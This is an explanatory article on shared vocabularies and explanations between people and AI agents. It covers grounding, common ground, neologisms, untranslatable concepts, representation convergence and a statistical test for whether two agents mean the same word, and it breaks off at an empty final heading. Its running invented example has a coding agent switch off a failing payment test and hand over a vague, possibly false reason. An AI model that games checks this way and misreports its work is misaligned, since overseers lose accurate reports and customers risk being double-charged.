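# Shared vocabularies between people and AI agents, and how agents explain their experience to one another

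## What a shared vocabulary and an explanation of experience are

People now give AI agents work that takes hours or days, such as repairing software, booking travel or surveying a scientific literature. For this to go well, the person and the agent must mean nearly the same things by the words that describe the task. Afterwards, the agent must be able to tell a person or another agent what happened and why. A shared vocabulary is a set of words for concepts and relations that two parties apply to the same cases, closely enough for their purpose. An explanation of experience is an account, in a shared vocabulary, of what an agent encountered and did in earlier work, for a listener who did not follow it.

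An invented example shows how the two depend on each other. A company asks a coding agent to correct how its online shop calculates tax. The shop's code comes with tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. One of them checks that a customer who presses "pay" twice pays only once. This test fails, so the agent runs it four more times without changing anything, and it passes three times and fails once. The agent then edits the test file so that the testing software skips this test from now on, finishes the tax work, and hands it over with the message "the test was flaky, so I skipped it". Programmers call a test flaky when it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The agent's eight words contain a concept ("flaky"), a causal relation ("so") and a past event (the skipping), and any of these can be wrong while the others are right.

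### Agents and the records they leave

A language model is a program that computes likely continuations of a text. A language-model agent combines such a model with surrounding software, called a scaffold. The scaffold carries out the actions the model specifies, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next action. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) names two differences between these agents and the AI agents of earlier decades. Language-model agents read and write open-ended text, whereas the older agents mostly worked with tightly structured inputs and outputs. The new agents also have a much wider range of tools for observing and changing the world.

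Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records of a working session. The plan is the agent's written account of what it will do, in prose or as a task list. The log is the scaffold's record of the agent's actions as they occur. The self-report is the agent's final message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the self-report but not the log, so the log can be used to check both. In the shop example, the plan might read "correct the tax function, then run all the tests", the log contains five runs of the payment test and one edit to the test file, and the self-report is the eight-word sentence, which omits much of what happened, as many self-reports do.

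"Experience" here means an agent's history of observations and actions, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results that came back. The word does not imply feeling. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it in a similarly technical sense, modelling experience as a string of symbols. Readers may still infer feeling, because an agent writes "I skipped it" just as a colleague would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use the human mind as a template for unfamiliar systems even where the underlying processes differ substantially, and that fluent conversation strengthens the habit.

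### Concepts, relations and words

A concept is a way of sorting cases together. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates: a representation in the mind, an abstract object such as the meaning of a word, or an ability, such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Treating concepts as abilities is convenient for comparing a person with a machine, since an observer can watch both of them sort. For example, a person or machine that has the concept of a flaky test can separate flaky tests from tests that fail every time, and will infer that a single pass proves little. One can have a concept without a word for it, and some concepts in language models may have no human word at all.

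People can also share a concept while holding different beliefs about what it covers. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, calls this surrounding information a conception. A patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles still refers to the same disease as the doctor. On one view that Shea reports, to communicate successfully, people must refer to the same thing and share the conceptions that matter in the context. A manager may know only that flaky tests are a nuisance, while a programmer knows that they often come from timing, network faults or leftover data. The two can discuss the payment test without trouble until a decision depends on knowing those causes.

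A relation is a link between concepts or events, such as "part of", "before" or "causes". Two parties can agree on what every noun means and still disagree about relations. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old, which one designer interprets as bright colours and cartoons and another as bold shapes and less text. The paper describes each interpretation as a frame, whose components include attributes, their values, relations among them, constraints and priorities. It locates a misunderstanding in whichever component differs. In the shop, the agent and the programmer may agree that the test's results vary but disagree about the cause. The agent thinks the test is badly written. The programmer suspects the shop itself, because two payments that arrive at nearly the same moment could make the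 test fail occasionally and could also charge a real customer twice. The paper doesn't require frames to be identical, only that any remaining differences don't matter for the joint task. The disagreement about why the test's results vary does matter here.

Examples do not settle what a word means either. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) defines a concept by the set of all data in which it could appear. One of its two ways of encoding a concept is a program that returns 1 for everything in that set and 0 for everything else. Any real set of examples is finite and fits several concepts. Photographs that an annotator has labelled "kitchen" may fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff" equally well. By the same reasoning, an agent that has seen many tests labelled "flaky" may have learnt that the word means "tests that programmers ignore".

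Building a shared vocabulary takes effort, but it makes later messages shorter. According to *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, conveying a concept takes much less information when both sides have had similar experience and abstracted it in similar ways, so a programmer can say "flaky" to another programmer but needs a paragraph to explain it to an outsider. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds that people develop shared words to learn what others are thinking and to communicate their own goals and needs.

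### Embeddings, activations and grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model splits text into words and parts of words and represents each piece by a long list of numbers. The list that represents a piece at the model's input is called its embedding. Training adjusts these numbers so that pieces that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. As the model processes a sentence, it computes many more numbers, called activations, which depend on the surrounding words. "Flaky" has the same embedding in a sentence about tests as in one about pastry, but different activations.

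Grounding is the connection between a word and the things, events or actions that people or machines use it to refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's classic illustration, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, but every string of characters leads only to more characters. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes what the dictionary lacks: people know what "chair" means partly because they have seen chairs, sat in them and felt the relief of sitting down.

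The literature uses "grounding" in at least five senses, two of which matter most here. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) defines referential grounding as a connection between a model's states or outputs and things beyond the model, and relational grounding as the way words or internal states relate to one another. A model that places "flaky" near "intermittent" and "unreliable" has some relational grounding. A coding agent can also connect the word to something beyond the model by running a test five times and using the results to decide whether to call it flaky, but it takes evidence to know whether a given agent does this.

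### Common ground

Common ground is what two parties know, and know that they both know, at a point in a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses two cases to distinguish it from merely shared information. If Betty writes separately to Fred and to Barney that she is coming to town, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, her visit is common ground between them.

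The chain "I know that you know that I know" can continue without end. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) calculates that its first four levels take 30 separate propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for ten. Nobody keeps track of that many. Clark prefers a finite account that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A fact is common ground if both parties know of some basis for it, such as a spoken agreement, and this basis indicates to each of them both the fact itself and that the other knows of the basis too. An agent's log could be such a basis if the agent and the company can both open it and each can tell that the other can, but not if it sits unread on a server.

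People extend their common ground step by step. In a conversation that Clark quotes, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the end of the question to check it, and answers only after he confirms. Clark holds that such checking should be good enough for current purposes. He also calls this process "grounding", but it is simpler to keep that word for the connection between words and the world and to call this process establishing common ground. The reader of a handover message often can't check, since the session may be over. The writer then has to guess what the reader already knows, as Clark's newspaper reporter does with an audience.

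Clark doubts that chatbots can have much common ground with people, because chatbots have no life history and belong to no community except that of English speakers. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" in a weaker sense, to mean a working agreement about things like the state of the world and the likely results of an action. They do not suggest that agents understand as people do. This weaker sense is enough for the shop example.

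### Three pairings of speaker and listener

When a person instructs an agent, the agent has to work out the purpose, which the person already knows. Bansal and colleagues say the person must convey what to achieve, which preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time. In one of their examples, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. In the shop, the company may have written "make sure all the tests pass" to mean that the code should be sound, but an agent could also satisfy those words by switching off the one test that fails.

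When an agent explains itself to a person, the person may not have seen any of the events involved. Bansal and colleagues divide communication from agent to person into what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused and whether it reached the goal. The skipped test is a side effect because the edit stays in the test file after the tax work is finished.

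*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) argues that two agents do not automatically share a vocabulary, even when they run on the same model, because each selects its words from its own context. Burgess counts three languages in any exchange: the sender's, the receiver's and the one they use between them. In his example, one agent has the commands PUT, GET and APPEND, and another has SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK. Every command of the first agent translates into the second's language, with APPEND becoming SEEK, FORWARD and SEND, but BACK has no counterpart in the first's. When a message passes through a chain of agents, each one in between can also distort it. For example, "One flaky test, switched off" can become "one flaky test" and then "tests fine".

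### What an explanation of experience needs

Breaking down the handover sentence gives five things that an explanation of experience needs. This list comes from one invented example rather than a published theory, though work on human and machine communication supports several of its items.

An explanation of experience requires a record of what happened. If the scaffold had kept only the latest result of each test, a programmer who asked how often the payment test failed would get either no answer or a plausible guess, and could not tell the guess from a recollection. The failure rate matters because two failures in five runs call for a different response from two in five hundred.

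The person and the agent have to use the words in the same way. If the agent calls any failure it cannot explain "flaky", it will also use the word for a test that failed all five times it ran, and the programmer will ignore a bug that charges customers twice every time. "Skipped" can mean leaving a test out of one run or switching it off for everybody, and a reader who assumes the first will expect the test to be back tomorrow. Even if the two have agreed on past cases, they may disagree on the next one. Achille and Soatto conclude that an outsider can confirm that a network has understood a concept only through continued interaction and checking.

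The speaker has to choose the information that this particular listener lacks. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) compares a self-explaining AI to a teacher who keeps a model of the learner. The programmer needs the error message and the number of passes and failures. The manager needs to know that the test guards against double charging and that it no longer runs. A second agent needs the name of the test and the line to remove. Sending all of them the whole log would make each item hard to find, but a mention without detail can leave the listener no better informed. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote two test scripts with different purposes and mentioned the testing in its report. A language model given only the report could not tell which scripts existed or what each was for.

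The account has to be faithful both to the record and to the causes of what the agent did. If the agent ran the test once, saw it fail and wrote "flaky", anyone who opens the log can catch the error. The word "so" is harder to check because it claims a cause. Suppose the results did vary, but the agent would have switched off any failing test to finish without failures. Everything the sentence reports then happened, but the reason it gives is false, and the log would look the same if the reason were true. To check the reason, someone would have to change the circumstances, for instance by giving the agent a test that fails every time and seeing whether it switches that one off too.

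Finally, the listener has to act on what the speaker said. Burgess's "Downstream Principle" holds that the receiver of a message determines what comes of it. Suppose the agent writes a full and accurate handover for a second agent, whose job is to release the new version of the shop once no test fails. The second agent finds no failures in the test results, because the payment test no longer runs, and releases the new version without acting on the handover. This requirement depends on someone other than the speaker, but what the listener does next is also the best evidence the speaker will get of having been understood. A programmer who reads the handover and starts to look at the timing of payments shows that they understood it, which a reply of "great, thanks" would not.

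## Arguments about whether human words are enough

In the online shop, programmers already had the word "flaky", and the agent only had to use it as they do. Suppose instead that after thousands of repairs, the agent sorts failing tests in a way no programmer ever has, and that this predicts which ones hide a real bug. It could describe each case at length, use the nearest familiar word, or use a new one. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about which of these would be enough. Although they can work out which conclusions follow from which assumptions, they can't establish by argument alone how often a trained model has a concept that people lack.

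### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words, or neologisms, to understand and control AI. They start from the premise that people and machines share some concepts but that each also has concepts the other lacks. Their example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo went on to win. The program may have recognised a pattern that people had never thought of. The example is suggestive, but the move could also have come from a deeper search using familiar concepts. Chess offers stronger evidence, because grandmasters have learnt new strategies from a program.

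Hewitt and colleagues expect differences even where human and machine concepts seem to overlap. Researchers at OpenAI found a single activation in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the network's version probably differs from the human one in ways that nobody has yet identified. People who see a familiar word tend to assume its full usual meaning. For example, a programmer who reads "flaky" in an agent's handover will assume it means what programmers mean by flaky tests, whether or not the agent sorts tests that way.

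A successful word, on this account, is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. The word must also be within the learner's reach, a condition based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A word for a subtle chess strategy may suit a grandmaster and be useless to a beginner, so whether a word is good depends on who will use it. Lastly, the word must combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Someone who had a word for a model's own idea of a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

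Hewitt and colleagues count a neologism as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, and they train a few such words into a language model as a proof of concept. They admit that neologisms do not settle whether an explanation is faithful to a model's concepts. This test does not require people to be right about what the word covers, and a word can be useful for months before anyone meets a case that shows they had misunderstood it.

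### Four opposing views

Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models grow, because language models have already progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can change a model's response drastically, for reasons people cannot follow. They add that machines with superhuman skill will probably widen the gap, since people by definition do not know how to do what they cannot do. But greater skill does not always require new concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone alive, using only concepts that schoolchildren know. Still, the reply exposes a weakness in the optimists' case, because they infer similar concepts from similar performance, which is not enough evidence on its own.

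A more modest objection is that people already have all the words they need. They often extend their knowledge with longer descriptions rather than new words, so researchers only need methods that translate machine concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may exist for any concept, but ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time the subject came up. This concedes the main point, because it weakens the "can't" in the paper's title to "can't conveniently". How much the inconvenience matters depends on how often the concept comes up. An agent that meets the same odd kind of failure forty times a day needs a word for it, but a paragraph is enough if the failure happens once a year.

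The objection may also look stronger than it is. An AI alignment researcher writing as tsvibt (2023) points out in *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* that ideas without words tend to get lost, which makes it seem as though every useful idea already has a word. But tsvibt also advises anyone coining a word to check first whether an existing word or a short phrase would do.

Other researchers would instead map the network completely, tracing every circuit and listing the function of every feature. Hewitt and colleagues answer that this becomes impractical as models grow, and that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the worm in any meaningful sense. The comparison is imperfect, because a wiring diagram omits much of what neurons do, whereas a researcher with access to a network can read every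 number in it and run it again. A better argument in the same paper is that anyone with such access already has the network's exact computation, and nobody considers that enough to understand it. A complete map also wouldn't avoid the naming problem, because whoever lists the features' functions has to put each one into words.

The last objection is that abstraction is a defect and that the goal should be an exact account of the mechanism, leaving out as little as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask at what level this account would stop, whether at layers, circuits, single units, program code, silicon or atoms. Their question answers anyone who rejects all abstraction, but few reverse engineers do, since even reconstructing a lost program involves naming its functions and variables. Their better point is that an exact account only tells the person about the machine, while a word also lets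 the person say something back. Checking whether a word matches what the network computes still requires some mechanical detail.

### No short name, or no expression at all

A concept without a short name can still be expressed in words, though people easily confuse lacking a name with being inexpressible. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue, *goluboy*, and darker blue, *siniy*, where English has only "blue". English speakers still see the difference and say "light blue".

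*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of the stronger claim. It suggests that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which it calls xeno-representations. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas does not qualify, since anyone who knows about humans and fish can understand a mermaid. In one invented example, a model represents love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, as points in one space. There is then a point halfway between them, and people have no idea what it would mean. The paper adds that this halfway point matters only if it belongs to a stable region that affects what the model does next.

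They use a counting argument to show that there is room for such distinctions. A network's state at a given moment is its list of activations. Any set of possible states defines a property, for instance the set of states in which the model represents Paris. Scientists describe properties with finite strings of symbols, including formulas and computer code. All the finite strings fit into one numbered list, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. If the numbers in a state can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and Cantor's theorem implies that the sets of states are too numerous for any numbered list. In that case, some properties have no finite description.

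This is correct for the idealised network, but a real one stores each number with a fixed number of bits, so it has a finite number of possible states. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties, and each can be described by a finite list of the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that real networks leave only a "complexity gap" between short descriptions and arbitrary ones.

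That gap is enormous even for ten activations of 16 bits each, which allow 2^160 states, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Any property can be specified with one bit per state, marking the state as "in" or "out". Fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than that, so almost every property's description is far too long for anyone to write down. For real networks, then, the counting argument is only about the length of descriptions, as was Hewitt and colleagues' reply about the house.

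Even the argument about length has little bearing on trained models. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that no network uses, as the paper acknowledges. A distinction that a network does use has a much shorter description, because the network's own code and weights compute it. Pierucci and colleagues also require that researchers be able to locate a xeno-representation and alter it by a repeatable procedure. Such a procedure, written down, is a finite description, so any xeno-representation that researchers could find would be describable. The same counting argument applies to brains and to pebbles on a beach, since the possible states of either form more sets than anyone could describe briefly.

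A better argument in the same paper distinguishes designation from interpretation. Researchers might have several thousand numbers that pick out a pattern in a model's activations. They might know which inputs strengthen the pattern and how suppressing it changes the model's output, and still be unable to say what it represents. If a concept is an ability to sort cases, these researchers have only a label for the concept, because they cannot sort a new case without running the model. Training might give them the ability, or it might be one that no human could acquire. That depends on how people learn, which we can't determine by counting strings.

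Pierucci and colleagues say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question, and their examples are hypothetical. They suggest that researchers might have missed xeno-representations because most methods start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "truth", and search the network for a match, which mainly finds what people can already name. The lack of discoveries therefore proves little, but that does not make a discovery more likely. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting with the model instead, by finding a structure that recurs, changing it to see whether behaviour changes, and only then trying to interpret it. A structure that stays stable while every interpretation of it remains weak would be a candidate, though it might just need a better interpreter, and they accept that it could turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

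### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that two minds could organise the world in ways that cannot be translated into each other. He ties conceptual schemes to languages, so speakers of different languages share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. He argues that we have no need to speak of two schemes if we can interpret someone, and "no ground for speaking of two" if we can't. Wrisley (2011), in *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, reconstructs the reasoning behind the second claim as follows. A different scheme that fits the world would have to be true yet untranslatable, and we cannot make sense of a language like that. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), the conclusion is that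 we cannot make good sense even of the idea that different cultures or periods conceptualise the world differently.

The same dilemma applies to xeno-representations. If researchers can say what activates a pattern, what it resembles and what it changes, they have begun to interpret it. If they can't say any of this, they have no reason to call it a concept rather than a by-product of training. Pierucci and colleagues would answer that a proven effect on behaviour is reason enough. They have a point, because Davidson was writing about speakers who hold sentences true. In his account, which he developed from W. V. Quine's thought experiment about a linguist translating an unknown language, an interpreter must assume that the speaker is right about most things. A pattern of activations isn't right or wrong about anything until someone has worked out what it represents.

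The argument applies better to an agent's messages than to its activations. A programmer can compare a coding agent's reports with the files and the test results. If most of the reports make sense, one strange term will stand out against them. But on Davidson's view, there is no general way to decide whether such a difference lies in concepts or in beliefs. If an agent calls a test "flaky" when the test failed all five runs, the agent may use the word differently from programmers, or it may have misread the results.

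Philosophers still dispute Davidson's argument. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, holds that Davidson illustrated a way to keep the distinction between a scheme and its content even while attacking it. Even if Davidson is right that a translation exists, it may be long. His argument therefore challenges the claim that some machine concepts can't be expressed in human words, but it doesn't weaken the practical case for new words.

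### Do models converge on the same representations?

People who expect the gap to close can cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are approaching one shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues report that the larger vision models and language models are, the more closely they match in which items they represent as similar.

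Their main measure uses 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. An image scores 0.2 if two of the ten match, and the result is the average over all the images. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

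Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can raise such scores. On measures that compare the whole layout of two sets of representations, wider networks score higher even when the data are unrelated. Deeper networks score higher on any measure, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With more layers, a high score is more likely to occur by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, repeated the procedure, and reset the zero point to a score that shuffled data rarely exceed.

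Gröger and colleagues then examined 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one measure that compares whole layouts, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On a measure of nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

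The agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a poor match because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model can then find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so the two make sensible but different choices. The average overlap between image and text models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models that work with the same kind of data held steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They compare the models to animals with overlapping *Umwelten*, a biologist's term for the world as a species perceives it.

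Some of this conflict comes from the measurements. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the rival studies apply tests of different strictness, so the same pair of models can pass one test and fail another. The ten nearest neighbours also lie closer together in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. For whole-layout measures, the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among all layers. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the whole layout converges.

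Caption quality also affects how closely language models agree with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer agree better with vision models as they become more capable. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that the trend returns when the captions are good. The correlation between a model's score on a broad knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed, human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length. A likely reason, given in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), is that a model's representation of a caption reflects both the scene and arbitrary details of the caption's wording. Even with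 good captions, the overlap between vision and language models reached only a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

The measurements do not establish what the shared structure represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that it must reflect meaning, because fairly simple linear transformations can line up representations from text, sound, images and brain recordings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and calls for a criterion to determine what a representation stands for. The shuffled captions make it unlikely that the overlap of neighbours is pure chance, but they do not provide such a criterion.

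A larger difficulty for a shared vocabulary is that these comparisons are only between models. As Pierucci and colleagues note, two models could converge on a distinction that people do not have. The results are also much stronger evidence of agreement on broad categories than on details. Broad agreement is some help to a programmer who needs an agent to tell a test from a payment, but the trouble in the shop was over what counts as "flaky".

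### Symbols as a common medium

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that an AI system should be able to exchange symbols with people, even if it uses none internally, because people still need to talk to it. They see two alternatives. People could learn the machine's internal representations, which they call a poor way to design our own future, or both sides could exchange raw data, such as videos, highlighted parts of images or recorded movements. In the shop, exchanging raw data would mean giving the programmer a recording of the whole session instead of a sentence about it.

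Kambhampati and colleagues argue that raw data would place an intolerable load on people, and suggest that this load may be why humans evolved symbolic language. They note that even basketball players have terms for their moves, although most of the skill is hard to put into words. They do not measure the load, but the claim is plausible for tasks with explicit rules and plans. They accept that images and demonstrations also have a place, and ask only for a symbolic channel alongside them.

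The symbols have to be ones that people already understand. Abstractions that a machine develops for its own efficiency would not work, because nothing makes them match human ones. In an earlier system from the group, the user supplies concepts, with examples of what does and doesn't fall under each, and software learns to recognise them in the situations the agent meets. When the user asks why the agent chose one plan over another, the system uses samples from the agent's decision model to work out what each action requires and costs, then answers in the user's terms. If it finds no explanation, it infers that the vocabulary may lack a concept.

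Either side may then have to learn new terms. The system can ask the person for the missing term and show which part of a scene it needs the term for. But if the machine is more capable than people, their vocabulary may fall short instead, and the machine would have to teach them, much as tutoring software does. The two sides may also use the same word for different cases. Kambhampati and colleagues call all of this vocabulary reconciliation. They warn that a system interpreting a person's behaviour may not notice that it lacks a term, because it can settle on a wrong interpretation that its existing terms can express. To guard against this, they suggest that the system never become fully certain of any interpretation.

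This position is close to that of Hewitt and colleagues, but Kambhampati and colleagues start with human words and add to them when an explanation fails, while Hewitt and colleagues expect the mismatch from the outset and want new labels to mark it. Starting with familiar words takes less work, and a failed explanation is at least some evidence that a new word is necessary. However, the system builds its explanation separately from the process that made the decision, so the explanation may give the wrong reason even if it uses every word exactly as the listener does. The case for symbols also depends on what people can understand, so it applies to communication between two agents only when a person has to read the exchange.

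## Formal tests of whether two parties mean the same thing

To find out whether an agent and a programmer use "flaky" the same way, we can show both the same test results, ask which tests are flaky, and compare their answers. W. V. Quine based an account of meaning on this kind of comparison in *Word and Object* (1960). In his thought experiment, which Davidson later developed, a linguist among speakers of an unknown language sees a rabbit run past and hears someone say "gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when speakers assent or dissent. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of "gavagai" for a speaker as the situations that would prompt assent and those that would prompt dissent. He treated these situations as patterns of stimulation at one person's senses, so comparing two people requires a further assumption. Later formal versions use public events instead.

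Two speakers can give the same answer every time and still refer to different things. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are the attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A speaker who meant either of these by "gavagai" would assent in the same situations as one who meant the whole rabbit. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first have to translate the word for "same", which raises the same problem. In the shop, the programmer might apply "flaky" to a test and the agent to each failed run of it. Their answers would match until one test failed twice, the agent reported "two flaky ones", and the programmer looked for a second test. Matching answers show only that two parties sort cases alike, which is often enough for joint work.

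### Certifying words one at a time

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) turns stimulus meaning into a test for pairs of AI agents. In the paper's example, a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent counts any concern as high-risk, but the execution agent counts only severe cases, so real threats go unflagged although both agents appear to follow the same policy. Further training, different instructions or separate updates can cause such a mismatch even between agents with the same base model.

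The operator collects events that both agents can observe, such as transactions or posts, and gives each one a permanent public identifier. For each word, both agents judge a sample of these events and answer "assent", "dissent" or "neutral". A contradiction occurs when one agent assents and the other dissents. Events that either agent marks "neutral" do not count as comparisons. A tamper-evident ledger stores every answer, so an outsider can repeat the calculation.

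A sample may contain few contradictions by luck. To allow for this, Schoenegger and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, using a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If there are c contradictions in k comparisons, and p = c/k, the bound is

u = [p + z²/(2k) + z·√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k)

The number z depends on δ, the risk of error that the operator accepts. In the simulations, δ is 0.05, which makes z about 1.645, and a word passes only if the bound u is at most the threshold τ, which is also 0.05. For one contradiction in 100 comparisons, the numerator is about 0.0448 and the denominator about 1.027, so u is about 0.044 and the word passes. A second contradiction in those 100 comparisons raises u to about 0.059, and the word fails. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), which first falls below 0.05 at 52 comparisons.

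| Comparisons | Contradictions | Upper bound | Result at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.0504 | fails |
| 52 | 0 | 0.0495 | passes |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0436 | passes |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0586 | fails |
| 400 | 12 | 0.0475 | passes |
| 400 | 13 | 0.0505 | fails |

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of about 0.02 to 0.05 for safety-critical work and 0.10 to 0.20 for exploratory work. With the same δ, a word that never produces a contradiction needs 133 comparisons to meet a threshold of 0.02 and 25 to meet a threshold of 0.10.

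A word must also reach a minimum coverage, set at 10% in the simulations. Coverage is the number of events on which both agents gave a definite answer, divided by the number on which at least one did. The words that pass both checks form the certified core, and the agents may use only these words for decisions that depend on agreement. They can still use other words when little is at stake.

Because usage can drift, the operator periodically retests the core on fresh events and removes any word that fails. A removed word can return through renegotiation, where the agent with more definite verdicts on it sets the usage, the other agent adopts it, and both retake the test. Schoenegger and colleagues call the renegotiation step a sketch. The number of definite verdicts is a poor guide to whose usage is better, since an agent that always gives one would always prevail over an agent that stays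 neutral when the evidence is thin.

### Results with simulated agents and language models

The simulations used two agents and six colour words. Each run generated 1,000 events, 400 for the test and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. Random noise turned 5% of the answers neutral and reversed 1% of the rest. Two agents with identical policies disagreed 2.1% of the time, about the rate expected when noise reverses 1% of each agent's answers. When one agent used some words differently, they disagreed 7.4% of the time over all six words and 2.1% over the certified ones.

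With randomly different policies, disagreement fell from 40.7% to 1.8%, but in 95 of those 100 runs no word passed the test. The 1.8% must come from the other five runs, since agents without a common word have nothing to compare. Certifying no words is the right result for agents that share no usage, but it prevents misunderstanding only by leaving them no certified words to communicate with.

The test also rejects good words. Even with identical policies, only 3.8 of the six words passed on average, mainly because small samples make it hard to prove a low contradiction rate. For example, a word with a true contradiction rate of 2% passes only about 40% of the time with 100 comparisons, but more than 90% of the time with 400.

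To simulate drift, Schoenegger and colleagues changed how one agent used a word after the tenth of 50 rounds. Without retesting, average disagreement over the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. It stayed below 5% because the average included words whose use hadn't changed. Retesting removed the changed word, which brought disagreement back to about 2% but shrank the average core from 4.4 words to 3.5. Renegotiation raised the average core to 4.0 words.

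They then tried the protocol on two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained each version on 150 content-moderation examples, with different mixes of labels so that the two would diverge. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate", and the threshold was 0.06. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and restricting the models to those two cut disagreement by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%.

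The 2.6% is weak evidence because the measurement used only 50 new events. If each model gave one answer per word and event, the figure comes from at most 100 comparisons and reflects no more than two disagreements. The restriction also left the models unable to use certified words to tell each other that a post was harmful or that someone should escalate it.

### How far the guarantee reaches

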